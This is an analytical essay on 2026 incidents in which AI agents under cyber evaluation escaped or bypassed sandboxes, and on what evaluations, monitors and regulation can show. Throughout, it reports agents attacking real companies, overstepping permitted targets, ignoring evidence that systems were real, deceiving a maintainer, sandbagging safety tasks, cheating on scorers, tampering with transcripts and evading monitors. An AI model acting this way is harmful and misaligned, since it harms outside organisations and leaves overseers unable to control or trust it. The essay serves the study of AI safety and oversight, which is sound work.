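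The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks by submitting the one they had on the first night. OpenAI concludes that they did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score". This is worse news for sandbox designers than the theft of an answer sheet would have been, because they can't rely on an agent to stop attacking once it has what the test asks for. Some of these agents had held the correct flag for days and continued because of a rule that OpenAI was not applying.

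The agents' reasoning shows that they often recognised the attack as outside their task. One called the task "impossible" and wrote, "peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that hesitated to do unauthorised harm to a real system, but carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, others that they had nobody to report to.

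### The barrier

The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident, so most of what is known about why these failed comes from OpenAI.

The barrier failed even though OpenAI had, in its words, "tested and validated this sandbox". The weak point was the shared service, Artifactory. In the July repair, responders closed the hole they knew about but left in place the service where agents had found it. After the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses through Artifactory failed on July 6, but another succeeded less than two days later, which shows how little a repair can prove about a sandbox's security.

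A better sandbox would have fixed this. Without Artifactory, which OpenAI did remove after July 20, the agents would have lost both their way out and their main message board. Some of the flaws they used were also already known. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on July 19 agents took over a machine underneath the test environment through a publicly known weakness. In another run that day, a different model regained administrator rights with material that earlier agents had left behind. Installing security updates promptly and cleaning up properly after each run are ordinary maintenance, and they would have helped against both.

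### The monitoring

OpenAI already had programs that checked a model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of the company's training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of these programs would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

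This claim is plausible, but it describes OpenAI's monitoring as of late August. OpenAI had by then tuned it to find this type of behaviour, as part of its review after the incident, so the early July version might have done less well. "More than a day" also leaves open whether the page would have come before July 9, when the agents took over the application on Modal, almost two days before they got into Hugging Face.

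The need to measure a model's full ability explains the missing classifiers, but it does not excuse the lack of live monitoring, because a monitor that alerts a person blocks nothing until that person steps in. OpenAI also left out the standing instructions that tell its commercial models to stay within bounds. In early experiments after the incident, it found that adding the instructions and software used with ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

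Whether a better sandbox would have fixed the monitoring depends on how "sandbox" is defined. By Singh and colleagues' broad definition, OpenAI's sandbox was incomplete from the start. By OpenAI's narrower definition, a stronger sandbox would have left the company no better able to detect whatever got through it. The stolen sensor credentials show that monitoring also needs protection from the agents it watches.

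### The response to warnings

An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. When the monitoring alarm went off on June 27, responders found the right evaluation and understood how the agents were using Artifactory, but they let the run continue. The information OpenAI needed was also spread across the company. Eight days after the alarm, the leaders dealing with the outage did not know about the message board, although the June responders had identified it and another team had seen it in May.

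OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying blog post, published the same day, that they "should have". The blog post's wording is easier to defend, because by June 27 responders knew that agents meant to be isolated were communicating and moving through the network. That was reason enough to stop, even without knowing about the flaws the agents would find in July.

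A better barrier would not have corrected that decision. If OpenAI had halted the tests in June until it understood the message board, it would have had a strong reason to improve the barrier by removing Artifactory before the July runs. Instead, the company treated the outage as a security fault in one service, repaired that service in two days and restarted the tests. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

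A perfect barrier on July 7 would still have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, regardless of the monitoring and response. But OpenAI thought its barrier was sound, and only watching the agents could have shown that it wasn't. Even after the disclosure, the company had trouble tracking what it was running. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 OpenAI found one more version and shut it down too.

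## What did the other containment failures of 2026 have in common?

In the two months after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, Meta and Google each reported that their models had broken into real systems during tests, and OpenAI reported a second case. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, found that agents in one of its evaluations had targeted real people and organisations. Unlike OpenAI's agents in July, none of these models had to defeat a barrier, because they already had internet access. A contractor had left it open by mistake in the developers' cases, and AISI had allowed it deliberately.

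### Anthropic's search

Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It saw signs of trouble that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations, and by the next day it had identified three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces all three to test environments built by Irregular, an outside contractor. Each time, Anthropic's model Claude had to find a flag in an imitation network. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did, and neither company had noticed.

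In the most harmful incident, Irregular had given a fictional company a name that happened to match a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the imitation target, found the real company online and broke in. It took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In all four runs, the model identified the company as real but continued.

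In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. Fifteen outside systems installed it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that the model used to enter the company's database. In the third incident, an unreleased research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real. None of the three organisations had noticed an intrusion.

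The search had missed a case, even though it was designed to find such runs. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across a set from runs that also had internet access. One of them, from January, showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. That brings the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. The extra run hardly changes the failure rate of 1 in 23,500 calculated from the first search, but it went unnoticed for about seven months.

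Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it encountered was simulated. In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real in about 1% of its steps.

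Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original route to uploading the package only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Anthropic warns that the replays cannot perfectly reproduce the original test environment, but they still count against the July explanation, which relied on the model's stated beliefs. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July, because the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

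### Four developers and one contractor

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had done something similar. OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had broken into a real website that shared its name with the fictional target, then operated the site with credentials it had found. This incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face and did not require a previously unknown flaw.

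Meta disclosed its case on August 5. One of its models was told to hack a fictitious company and broke into a real one with a website of the same name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. Meta said that Irregular had wrongly allowed the model onto the internet. The only public indication of how much damage the model did comes from an unnamed source, who told Mann that it had also changed the company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

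Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on August 14, gives the contractor's account. The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get at sensitive data in a company's database. Irregular's engineers gave the company a name they believed was fictional, but their background check missed a little-known real domain. Internet access was unintentionally on, and models from several customers attacked that domain. Models from competing developers therefore seem to have broken into the same website. Irregular argued that the disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" because they all came from one scenario.

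That argument does not fit Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents each had a different scenario and only one depended on the shared name. Anthropic published far more detail, and its version is more credible. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected more broadly in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that several incidents can share a cause without being one incident. He also pointed out that Irregular's post contained nothing an outside reader could check.

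The post was also misleading about who was affected. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from all the relevant customers. But according to Constantin (2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*), it had told four developers in late July, and the fourth, Google, made its disclosure only later. A week before the post, Irregular had declined to tell Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) whether other clients had had the problem.

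Irregular has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Anthropic says its outside partners provide an independent assessment and more varied test environments than it could build alone. But when four developers hire the same firm, one wrong setting can affect all of them.

The arrangement also delayed the news. Each developer could see only its own transcripts, so only Irregular could tell that the same thing had happened to four customers, and it timed its own account to suit their disclosures.

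The discoveries depended heavily on one voluntary announcement. In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic searched its records in response and alerted the contractor Irregular, which then told OpenAI about OpenAI's second incident. If OpenAI had not announced the first incident, the Irregular cases might still be unknown.

### The UK institute's open door

AISI's incident took place during one of its own evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, on which seven models made a total of 122 runs. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

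Between July 25 and July 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Accounts of the incident differ because some count actions and others count runs. The technical report, as quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), gives 19 "instances" across 122 attempts, which is easy to misread as 19 affected runs. *Scientific American* also reports 19 actions in 10 runs.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OpenAI's July incident. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. These rates are rough because the runs influenced one another. One agent left messages on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, offering to cooperate. It also left accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that Sol reused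 an access token left in public by another developer's agent. Green's worry about agents passing instructions through a shared package store applies here to the public internet, which no tester can copy for each run.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented people to vouch for the code and press a maintainer to accept it. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented it.

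AISI stopped every run within an hour of its first alarm, on the morning of July 28. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. The alarm came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent that did the same over an ordinary connection might not have triggered the alarm.

AISI stresses that no model escaped its sandbox. The case still counts as a containment failure in the sense used here, because the agents reached systems that AISI had meant them to leave alone. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but did not explain what they could do on the open internet. AISI neither stated nor enforced the limits it intended for systems outside the range.

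### Flaws, settings and choices

The 2026 cases fall into three groups according to how the model got access: it exploited a flaw, the tester got a setting wrong, or the tester deliberately left access open. OpenAI's July incident belongs in the first group, as does a case that Anthropic reported in April. In that case, Mythos Preview was told to try to leave its sandbox, did so, and then took further steps that nobody had asked for. Only the further steps were a failure of control, because the test was meant to find out whether the model could escape.

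| Case | How the model got access | What the tester intended | What went wrong | How it came to light | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (April) | Flaw exploited | To see whether the model could leave its sandbox | It left, then took steps nobody had asked for | The test was looking for an escape | No outside victim reported |
| Anthropic at Irregular (from January) | Wrong setting | A hacking exercise without internet access | The internet was open in seven runs that led to break-ins | Anthropic's searches in July and August | Stolen credentials and data, deleted records |
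| OpenAI, Meta and Google at Irregular | Wrong setting | A hacking exercise against a fictional target | The internet was open; for OpenAI and Meta, the target's name matched a real website | Irregular told them in late July | Break-ins; Meta's model reportedly changed internal systems |
| AISI (July 25–28) | Deliberate openness | An attack on imitation networks, with the internet for downloading tools | Agents targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs | AISI's general security monitoring | None found |

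Stronger isolation would mainly have helped in the first group. Irregular needed someone to check, before each test, what the machines could reach. Such a check would have found no fault in AISI's network, because AISI had chosen to allow open access. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, as it admits, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls Anthropic's cases a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate failures by models. That explains how the models got onto the internet, but not why Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in AISI's tests, under a different tester and for a different reason. Anthropic's experiments suggest that the model matters too. In a simulated hacking task whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took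 a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models.

### Stuck agents and missing monitors

Many of the agents went outside their test environments when their task had stalled. Opus 4.7 could not reach its target, and the research model's target had shut down. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. OpenAI's agents in July were also often stuck. In replays, Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. Every time, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This remedy would not have prevented every failure, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

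The instructions were also poor. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access but did not forbid it to use the internet. A model that relies on that statement has a reason to treat real websites as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as orders. But an order can lose its effect quickly. In replays, a reminder to attack only the named targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

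Nobody was watching most of these tests closely as they ran. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Irregular says the incidents were hard to spot because they happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often hundreds of turns in, and the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks anyway. The difficulty is real, but an evaluation company could have foreseen it. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved the problem before selling its services.

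Live monitoring would probably have helped. Anthropic has since built a monitor that can block actions before they run, and found that it reliably catches what the models did in these incidents. Another of its new monitors, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the whole environment was simulated.

### A government tester with the same problem

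AISI is a public body, but in these tests it acted as a third-party evaluator, not a regulator. Its incident shows that public ownership does not make a sandbox safe. AISI gave up isolation to make the evaluation more realistic, and it had no live monitoring built for the evaluation. It started the evaluation on July 25, four days after OpenAI disclosed what its own agents had done to real companies in a hacking test. If governments took over dangerous testing from developers, they would face the same containment problem.

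The incident also complicates the most common criticism of the developers, which is that they were moving too fast to do things well, as Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says in the Philadelphia Inquirer article. Haste may well explain a lot at Irregular, which typically completes its evaluations in 48 to 72 hours. But AISI has no product to launch, and it still left internet access open for too long. Part of the problem, for public and private testers alike, is that models improved faster than testers changed their habits.

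AISI did better after the failure. It found its incident within days and published an account a week after the alarm, whereas Anthropic took months to find some of its cases. The Record contrasts AISI's technical report, which named the models, counted the incidents and gave times, with Irregular's post, which did none of this. Being a public body may have encouraged AISI to be open, though one case is weak evidence and Anthropic also published a lot.

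AISI plans to have METR review the incident independently. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR to investigate the four Irregular incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR's November report on Anthropic covered a separate subject, the company's use of AI in its own research (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR also runs evaluations, and METR (2026) wrote in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in them. METR helped investigate OpenAI's July incident too, so OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all turned to it for an outside view, and any blind spot in its methods may affect all three reviews.

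## If the sandbox holds, what do the test results show?

Developers run dangerous tests in a sandbox to learn how a model will behave once people use it. The results are valid only if the model's behaviour inside the sandbox predicts its behaviour outside, and a sandbox can contain a model perfectly without meeting that condition. Singh and colleagues treat containment as one of six assumptions behind any claim about a deployed system. The others concern how closely the test environment resembles the real one, which conditions the tests cover, what the monitors can observe, whether the results transfer to real use, and how the test is governed.

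The security firm Frontier Security tested the defensive skills of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on July 16, 2026. Frontier built the sandbox with Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, but a wrong setting left it connected to the internet. According to The Next Web (2026), the model downloaded the benchmark's answer key from GitHub and read off the solution. It attacked nobody, but the result was void because it showed only that Kimi could find an answer key. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that Frontier blamed both the leak and the model's lack of internal guardrails, while AISI held the software's users responsible.

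AISI had meanwhile tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In one test, Kimi had to carry out a 32-step attack on an imitation company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. CAISI (2026) reports no escape and appropriately concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if somebody directs it and gives it a way in. The imitation network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result provides little evidence about whether Kimi could attack a well-guarded company.

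Either property can also fail without the other. In CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, an agent must disrupt a server through one specified flaw. CAISI found in 2025 that several models had produced the required disruption without using the flaw. These models stayed inside the sandbox but got credit for a skill they had not shown. In OpenAI's July incident, the sandbox failed, but the attack on Hugging Face was direct evidence that the agents could break into a real company.

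| | The result is valid | The result is not valid |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox held | Kimi K3 on the imitation network, for weakly defended targets | CVE-Bench tasks solved without the specified flaw |
| The sandbox failed | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, as evidence of hacking ability | Kimi K3 and the downloaded answer key |

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The usual fear is the reverse, that models will behave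 better when they recognise a test. Infobae also reports that the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The models' success depended most on their guesses about the test's purpose. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. The rate fell to 22.8% when the model guessed that it should resist planted malicious instructions, which would make ignoring a warning look right. Hsu and Arnesen then checked this with an experiment. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose substantially raised its score and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it.

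So the gap may not run in the same reassuring direction in other tests. A model that correctly guesses a test's purpose could look safer than it is. Testers also can't correct for the gap by adding a fixed amount, because with gaps like these, a test score of 50% could mean 60% or 87% in real use. The test cases also only approximately matched the real ones, and the sample was small, with six models from one developer.

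Anthropic measures test recognition differently, using interpretability tools to look for it in a model's internal workings. A judge model concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This is a good objection, because without that estimate nobody can tell whether the audit makes the model look worse or better than it is.

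Models will probably get better at recognizing when they are being tested. OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about how a task is graded or overseen as one type of training went on. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, more capable models are also better at noticing invented data and inconsistent replies from simulated tools, so an environment that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Replaying real conversations does not avoid this, because the tools are still simulated.

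Bad behaviour still matters, though, when the model thought it was in a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt AISI's July evaluation as a simulation to study why Mythos 5 had targeted real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models. A stated belief that nothing is real may therefore be more of an excuse than a cause, and the researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence.

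Models may also do less than they can. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work to make models more capable. The model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the capability description, according to the OpenAI post quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the real sessions in which staff had first noticed the problem. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, sees no evidence of a strategy and suspects that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly. Whatever the reason, if the wording of a capability test had the same effect, the test would dangerously understate what the model can do.

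### Cheating and leaked answers

Most of these worries concern what a model does because it suspects a test, but a model can also cheat without suspecting one. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines hacking tasks in which a model must find a flag within set rules. AISI counted it as cheating when a model went outside the task's scope or broke a rule to find the flag. Another AI model read the runs and marked these actions. Because it could miss some, AISI treats the counts as minimums.

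All five models that AISI tested, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. The models searched for solutions online, probed the evaluation software for the answer, or attacked machines that were not the target. In one test, which was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI acknowledges that it could have worked against less secure systems.

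Asking the models afterwards was of little use, because they did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. In some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI therefore has people read transcripts before it publishes a capability result, and to its knowledge no published result has included a successful cheat. Reading transcripts takes time that evaluators do not always have. AISI notes that METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol suffered significantly from cheating.

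More capable models did not cheat more often in AISI's tests, which suggests that training matters more than ability. Newer figures from the testing company Gray Swan support this. Across 25 scenarios that gave models a chance to score well without doing the task, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Developers can evidently reduce cheating. But a model may recognise that a scenario built to tempt it is a test, so the lowest rates need checking against real use.

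A single successful cheat distorts a score more when the test has fewer tasks. CAISI searched its old evaluation logs with an AI tool and had people confirm each successful cheat. OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five of 498 software repair tasks by tricks such as disabling a check, which raised its score by one percentage point. CAISI ran CVE-Bench with only 15 tasks, so one false success would add almost seven points. Tests of dangerous abilities are often small because experts have to build each task by hand.

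Many misleading test results come from answers available online. In Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a puzzle by looking up the answer and one in which the older o3 had. Cutting off internet access would have prevented these. But CAISI also found that agents had discovered a Cybench solution in a settings file accidentally left inside the test environment, which cutting off access would not have prevented.

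Cheating on a test can make people too cautious about a model or not cautious enough, depending on what the test measures. If a model cheats on a test of attack skills, the developer may think it is more dangerous than it is and add unnecessary safeguards. If it cheats on a test of defensive skills, as Kimi K3 did, someone may trust it to protect a real network.

### Short tests and long use

Many safety tests last minutes or hours, while developers now let some models work for days or weeks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks, which the company gave to a small number of staff. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one case, staff had told it to post a result only to an internal channel, but after about an hour of attempts it got past the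 sandbox's restrictions and published the result on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people had already seen it, and six later record entries in a public contest built on it.

None of OpenAI's tests before this internal release had caught these failures. The company paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. The episode is a fair argument for careful internal release, but OpenAI learned about the problem from an unintended publication that it could not take back.

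Part of the gap follows from the same arithmetic as for repeated test runs. Suppose that an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something seriously wrong in each hour of work. A one-hour test would catch it 0.1% of the time, but over 100 hours the chance is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

This assumes the hourly risk stays constant, which is probably too optimistic. OpenAI found that its models got worse at retaining their instructions in long sessions, so the hundredth hour may well be riskier than the first.

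### Safeguards off in the test, on in the product

A test with the safeguards off measures a model that ordinary customers cannot use. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows how easily this can mislead. On the imitation network, the best American models reached step 28.5 on average, compared with 17 for Kimi. But CAISI had tested the American models with safeguards disabled, while Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Any Kimi user can therefore get close to the 17 steps measured, but a user of an American model would have to defeat its safeguards first to reach 28.5.

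The difficulty of bypassing a model's safeguards changes over time. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement of December 2025, states that AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. Finding a general method took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with the next, roughly 40 times as long. Tests of the version without safeguards were still the better guide to what an attacker with a day to spare could do, but they greatly overstated the danger from a casual user.

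Developers often test models with and without safeguards, but they still have to judge how often people will get past the safeguards, because the sandbox provides no information about that.

### Records and monitors

All of these checks rely on the tester being able to see what the model did. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls this monitorability and defines it as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. The technical report behind that announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

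*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests in which researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No earlier model had solved problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will miss anything the model can work out without writing.

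AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it actually made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure leaves out refusals, which made up 64% of the model's runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there:

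0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16.

AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The experiment measures what the model can do when asked, not how often it would try to escape. The result still matters for dangerous testing, where an agent trying to escape may face a similar monitor. AISI considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

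The records can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of their roughly 1,300 transcripts from the July incident, or about 7%, contained altered tool records, which misrepresented what a tool had done. At least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In every case the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not a human.

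Every alteration that Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious experiment, and none changes the main account of the attack. They also looked for subtler alterations, which are harder to find. They found none but could not rule them out, so 7% is a minimum. They also could not rule out that the AI agents that did most of their reading had misled them.

A log is good evidence only to the extent that the agent could not change it or the tools that feed it. Storing a copy elsewhere is not enough, because a copy of a false entry is still false. Testers need to compare the transcript with a separate record, such as the network traffic seen by a machine that the agent cannot reach. Singh and colleagues include attacks on the evidence in their threat model for this reason. Without that comparison, a clean transcript could come from a well-behaved agent or from one that forged it.

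### Harms outside any closed test

Some harms depend on the world outside the sandbox, and a closed test cannot show them however well it runs:

- Many people may misuse a model in ways that no tester thought of. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has only a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 test runs, but it would happen about 1,000 times a day in a product with a billion daily conversations.
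- A model's surroundings can turn a harmless instruction into a harmful one. An agent inside OpenAI disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages and it took the alerts to be included, as OpenAI reports.
- Effects on society, such as changes in jobs or in what people believe, come from the combined use of many systems over years.
- A system can change after release. Its owner may connect it to new tools, its performance may drift, or, if its weights are public, someone may remove its safeguards.

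A March 2026 report by the US standards agency NIST treats such matters as a separate field of work. Two of its six categories of monitoring after release cover how people interact with a system and the system's large-scale effects on society, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*. NIST found little research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time, and few ways for organisations to share information about incidents.

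Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and failures, lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 the year before. These incidents show that a lot goes wrong after testing is over, but the 55% increase does not show that systems became more dangerous, because it partly reflects wider use and more reporting.

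### Dangers that testers found in time

Defenders of testing rightly reply that imperfect tests have repeatedly revealed dangerous abilities before release. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's evaluations put GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at the company's highest level for cyber capability, and OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet before releasing them. The tests revealed this capability even though Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for making the model's weights public.

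Flawed scores can also rank models correctly. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, models that did better on the warnings test tended to do better in real use, despite the large gap between test and real-use results. Testers can search for failures instead of waiting for them. OpenAI now gives other AI agents a lot of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost data.

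In nearly all of these successes, testers found something. If a model breaks into an imitation network by the intended route, the tester knows it can do so, even if the model suspected it was being tested. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or it may have run out of time, missed a tool or held back. Test results are therefore much better evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, and a developer who wants to release a model usually needs to show that it is safe.

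## What can a regulator do that a sandbox cannot?

A sandbox restricts a model but not the company that builds it. People at that company decide what to connect to the sandbox, which safeguards to switch off, who monitors the test, when to stop it and whom to tell. Several of these decisions went wrong in the OpenAI case.

The people who make these decisions work for a company that gains from finishing the test, while much of the damage from a bad decision can fall on outsiders. That is the basis for arguing that someone who does not share the company's interest should be able to check the decisions and, if necessary, overrule them. After July, it is hard to dispute that the company's decisions matter, but it is less clear how much power an outsider needs over them.

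### Who decides and who pays

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, count 64 days from OpenAI's first internal warning on May 26 to July 29, when the company found a last copy of the research model still running. They argue that talk of "rogue" agents hides what managers decided in that time, and that an investigation focused on the model's behaviour risks helping the company defend itself. Branch (2026), writing for the advocacy group Public Citizen, makes a similar case in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, pointing out that OpenAI chose the test's conditions and objectives and which safeguards to leave off. Neither argument requires the agents' behaviour to have been predictable, since a company can be responsible for leaving a test running after an alarm either way.

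Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, describe a conflict of interest in which developers evaluate the safety of their own models, decide which failures matter and choose what to tell the public. They write that if Boeing found a structural problem while testing an aircraft, it would not decide alone whether the plane could fly. They support a bill that would license outside verifiers, but their point doesn't depend on the bill.

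The conflict can affect honest people too. A manager who halts a test delays results immediately, while the benefit is a breach that never happens, which nobody can see. The same conflict affects disclosure. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident itself, but its agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI chose not to disclose the hijackings until Reuters reported them.

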